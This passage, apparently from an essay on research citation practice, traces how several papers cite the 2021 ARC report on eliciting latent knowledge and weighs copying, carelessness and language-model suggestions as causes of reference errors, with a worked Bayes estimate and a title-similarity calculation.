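| The title matches the author's phrase | A correct reference, a sentence that uses the words in an older sense, and nothing else from the report | No example |
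| The author copied the reference from another paper | The same unusual error or wording as in an earlier paper | Shared wording in two papers; credit to a later paper in *MechELK* |
| The report does discuss fine-tuning | Mention of training on easy questions, or of the risk that this fails on hard ones | Mallen and colleagues name this risk, in an accurate citation |
| The author knows both literatures and means the link | Separate sources for each meaning, and an explanation of the connection | Strongest in Burns and colleagues |
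| A language model suggested the reference | Invented details, or a real paper attached to the wrong claim | Mismatched references in *MechELK*, which have other possible causes |

The clearest evidence is of authors who knew what they were citing. Burns and colleagues thank Christiano for discussions in their acknowledgments, and they cite separate papers for prompting. Mallen and colleagues cite a later essay by Christiano on ELK and an entry in a contest for solutions to the problem. Someone who had seen only the report's title would be unlikely to know about either.

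Mallen and colleagues' paper and *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* share wording, which suggests that text passed from one to the other. This could be copying, but researchers also reuse their own descriptions, as some of the physicists repeated their own misprints. The shared wording doesn't show that anyone failed to read the report, and the citation is still for the right subject.

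*MechELK* is harder to explain. Its mistaken credit to Mallen and colleagues would make sense if its author had relied on their paper, or on a summary of it, and lost track of who had done what. But Mallen and colleagues give the name of CCS almost exactly as Burns and colleagues do, so *MechELK*'s author evidently didn't copy the garbled name directly from their paper.

In its other bad references, *MechELK* cites real papers for claims that those papers don't support. A language model could have suggested these citations, but the errors could also come from ordinary carelessness. The paper it cites for representation engineering and the one it should have cited are both "Zou et al., 2023", so a person could have picked the wrong entry from a list. It's impossible to tell from the published text which happened.

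The simplest explanation for the expected mistake would be that an author cited the report because its title matched the terms they were using. This would also be among the hardest explanations to confirm, because the reference would be correct and contain no odd wording to trace. A language model that chose the report for its title would leave the same evidence. The citing paper's date could help a little, because an author writing in early 2022 is less likely to have used a language model to find sources than one writing in 2026.

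### Tracing one reference

The 2021 report has appeared in reference lists in at least two forms:

- Burns and colleagues give the title as "Eliciting latent knowledge", the publisher as "ARC" and the year as 2022.
- Mallen and colleagues give the full title, including "How to tell if your eyes deceive you", the publisher's full name and the date December 2021.

Both entries link to the same online document, but this is not evidence of copying, because anyone who found the document would have the same address. Only an entry's peculiarities can help trace where it came from.

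Suppose several papers from 2023 or later list the report with the short title and the year 2022. A natural guess would be that the entry was copied from the well-known paper by Burns and colleagues. The guess would be stronger if the later papers also cited that paper, used the abbreviation "ARC" and described the ELK problem in similar words. Several shared peculiarities are much less likely to be a coincidence than one, as with the three distortions in the Ortega quotation.

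How much a repeated error proves depends on how easily other people could have made it. Suppose that 20 percent of later authors copy the entry from Burns and colleagues, and that 20 percent of the rest arrive at the same form in some other way. (Both numbers are invented.) By Bayes' theorem,

chance that an author with the 2022 form copied it = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 56 percent

That is slightly better than even. If only 2 percent of the others would have produced the same form, as with a particular misprint in a page number, the chance would be about 93 percent.

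Authors could easily produce the 2022 form independently. Many drop subtitles, and people who first read a December report in January could give the wrong year. If a citation database listed the short title and the wrong year, two authors could also import the same entry without seeing each other's papers. Checking this would require knowing what the main databases listed at the time, since someone may have corrected the entry later.

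Automatic tools can't settle the matter either. To measure the similarity of two titles, Sakai and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer title, and subtracted the result from 1. The short title has 26 characters and the full one has 64, so their similarity is 1 − 38/64, or about 41 percent. A program given only the full title would flag the short one as a possible invention, although a person would recognize it immediately.

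The entry for the report in Burns and colleagues' paper shows why such errors should not be given too much weight. It has the wrong year and only half the title, yet they describe the ELK problem accurately and had discussed their work's longer-term impact with one of the report's authors. At least two later papers did not repeat the error. Mallen and colleagues cite Burns and colleagues' paper and could have copied its entry, but theirs has the full title and the right date. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also gives the right year.
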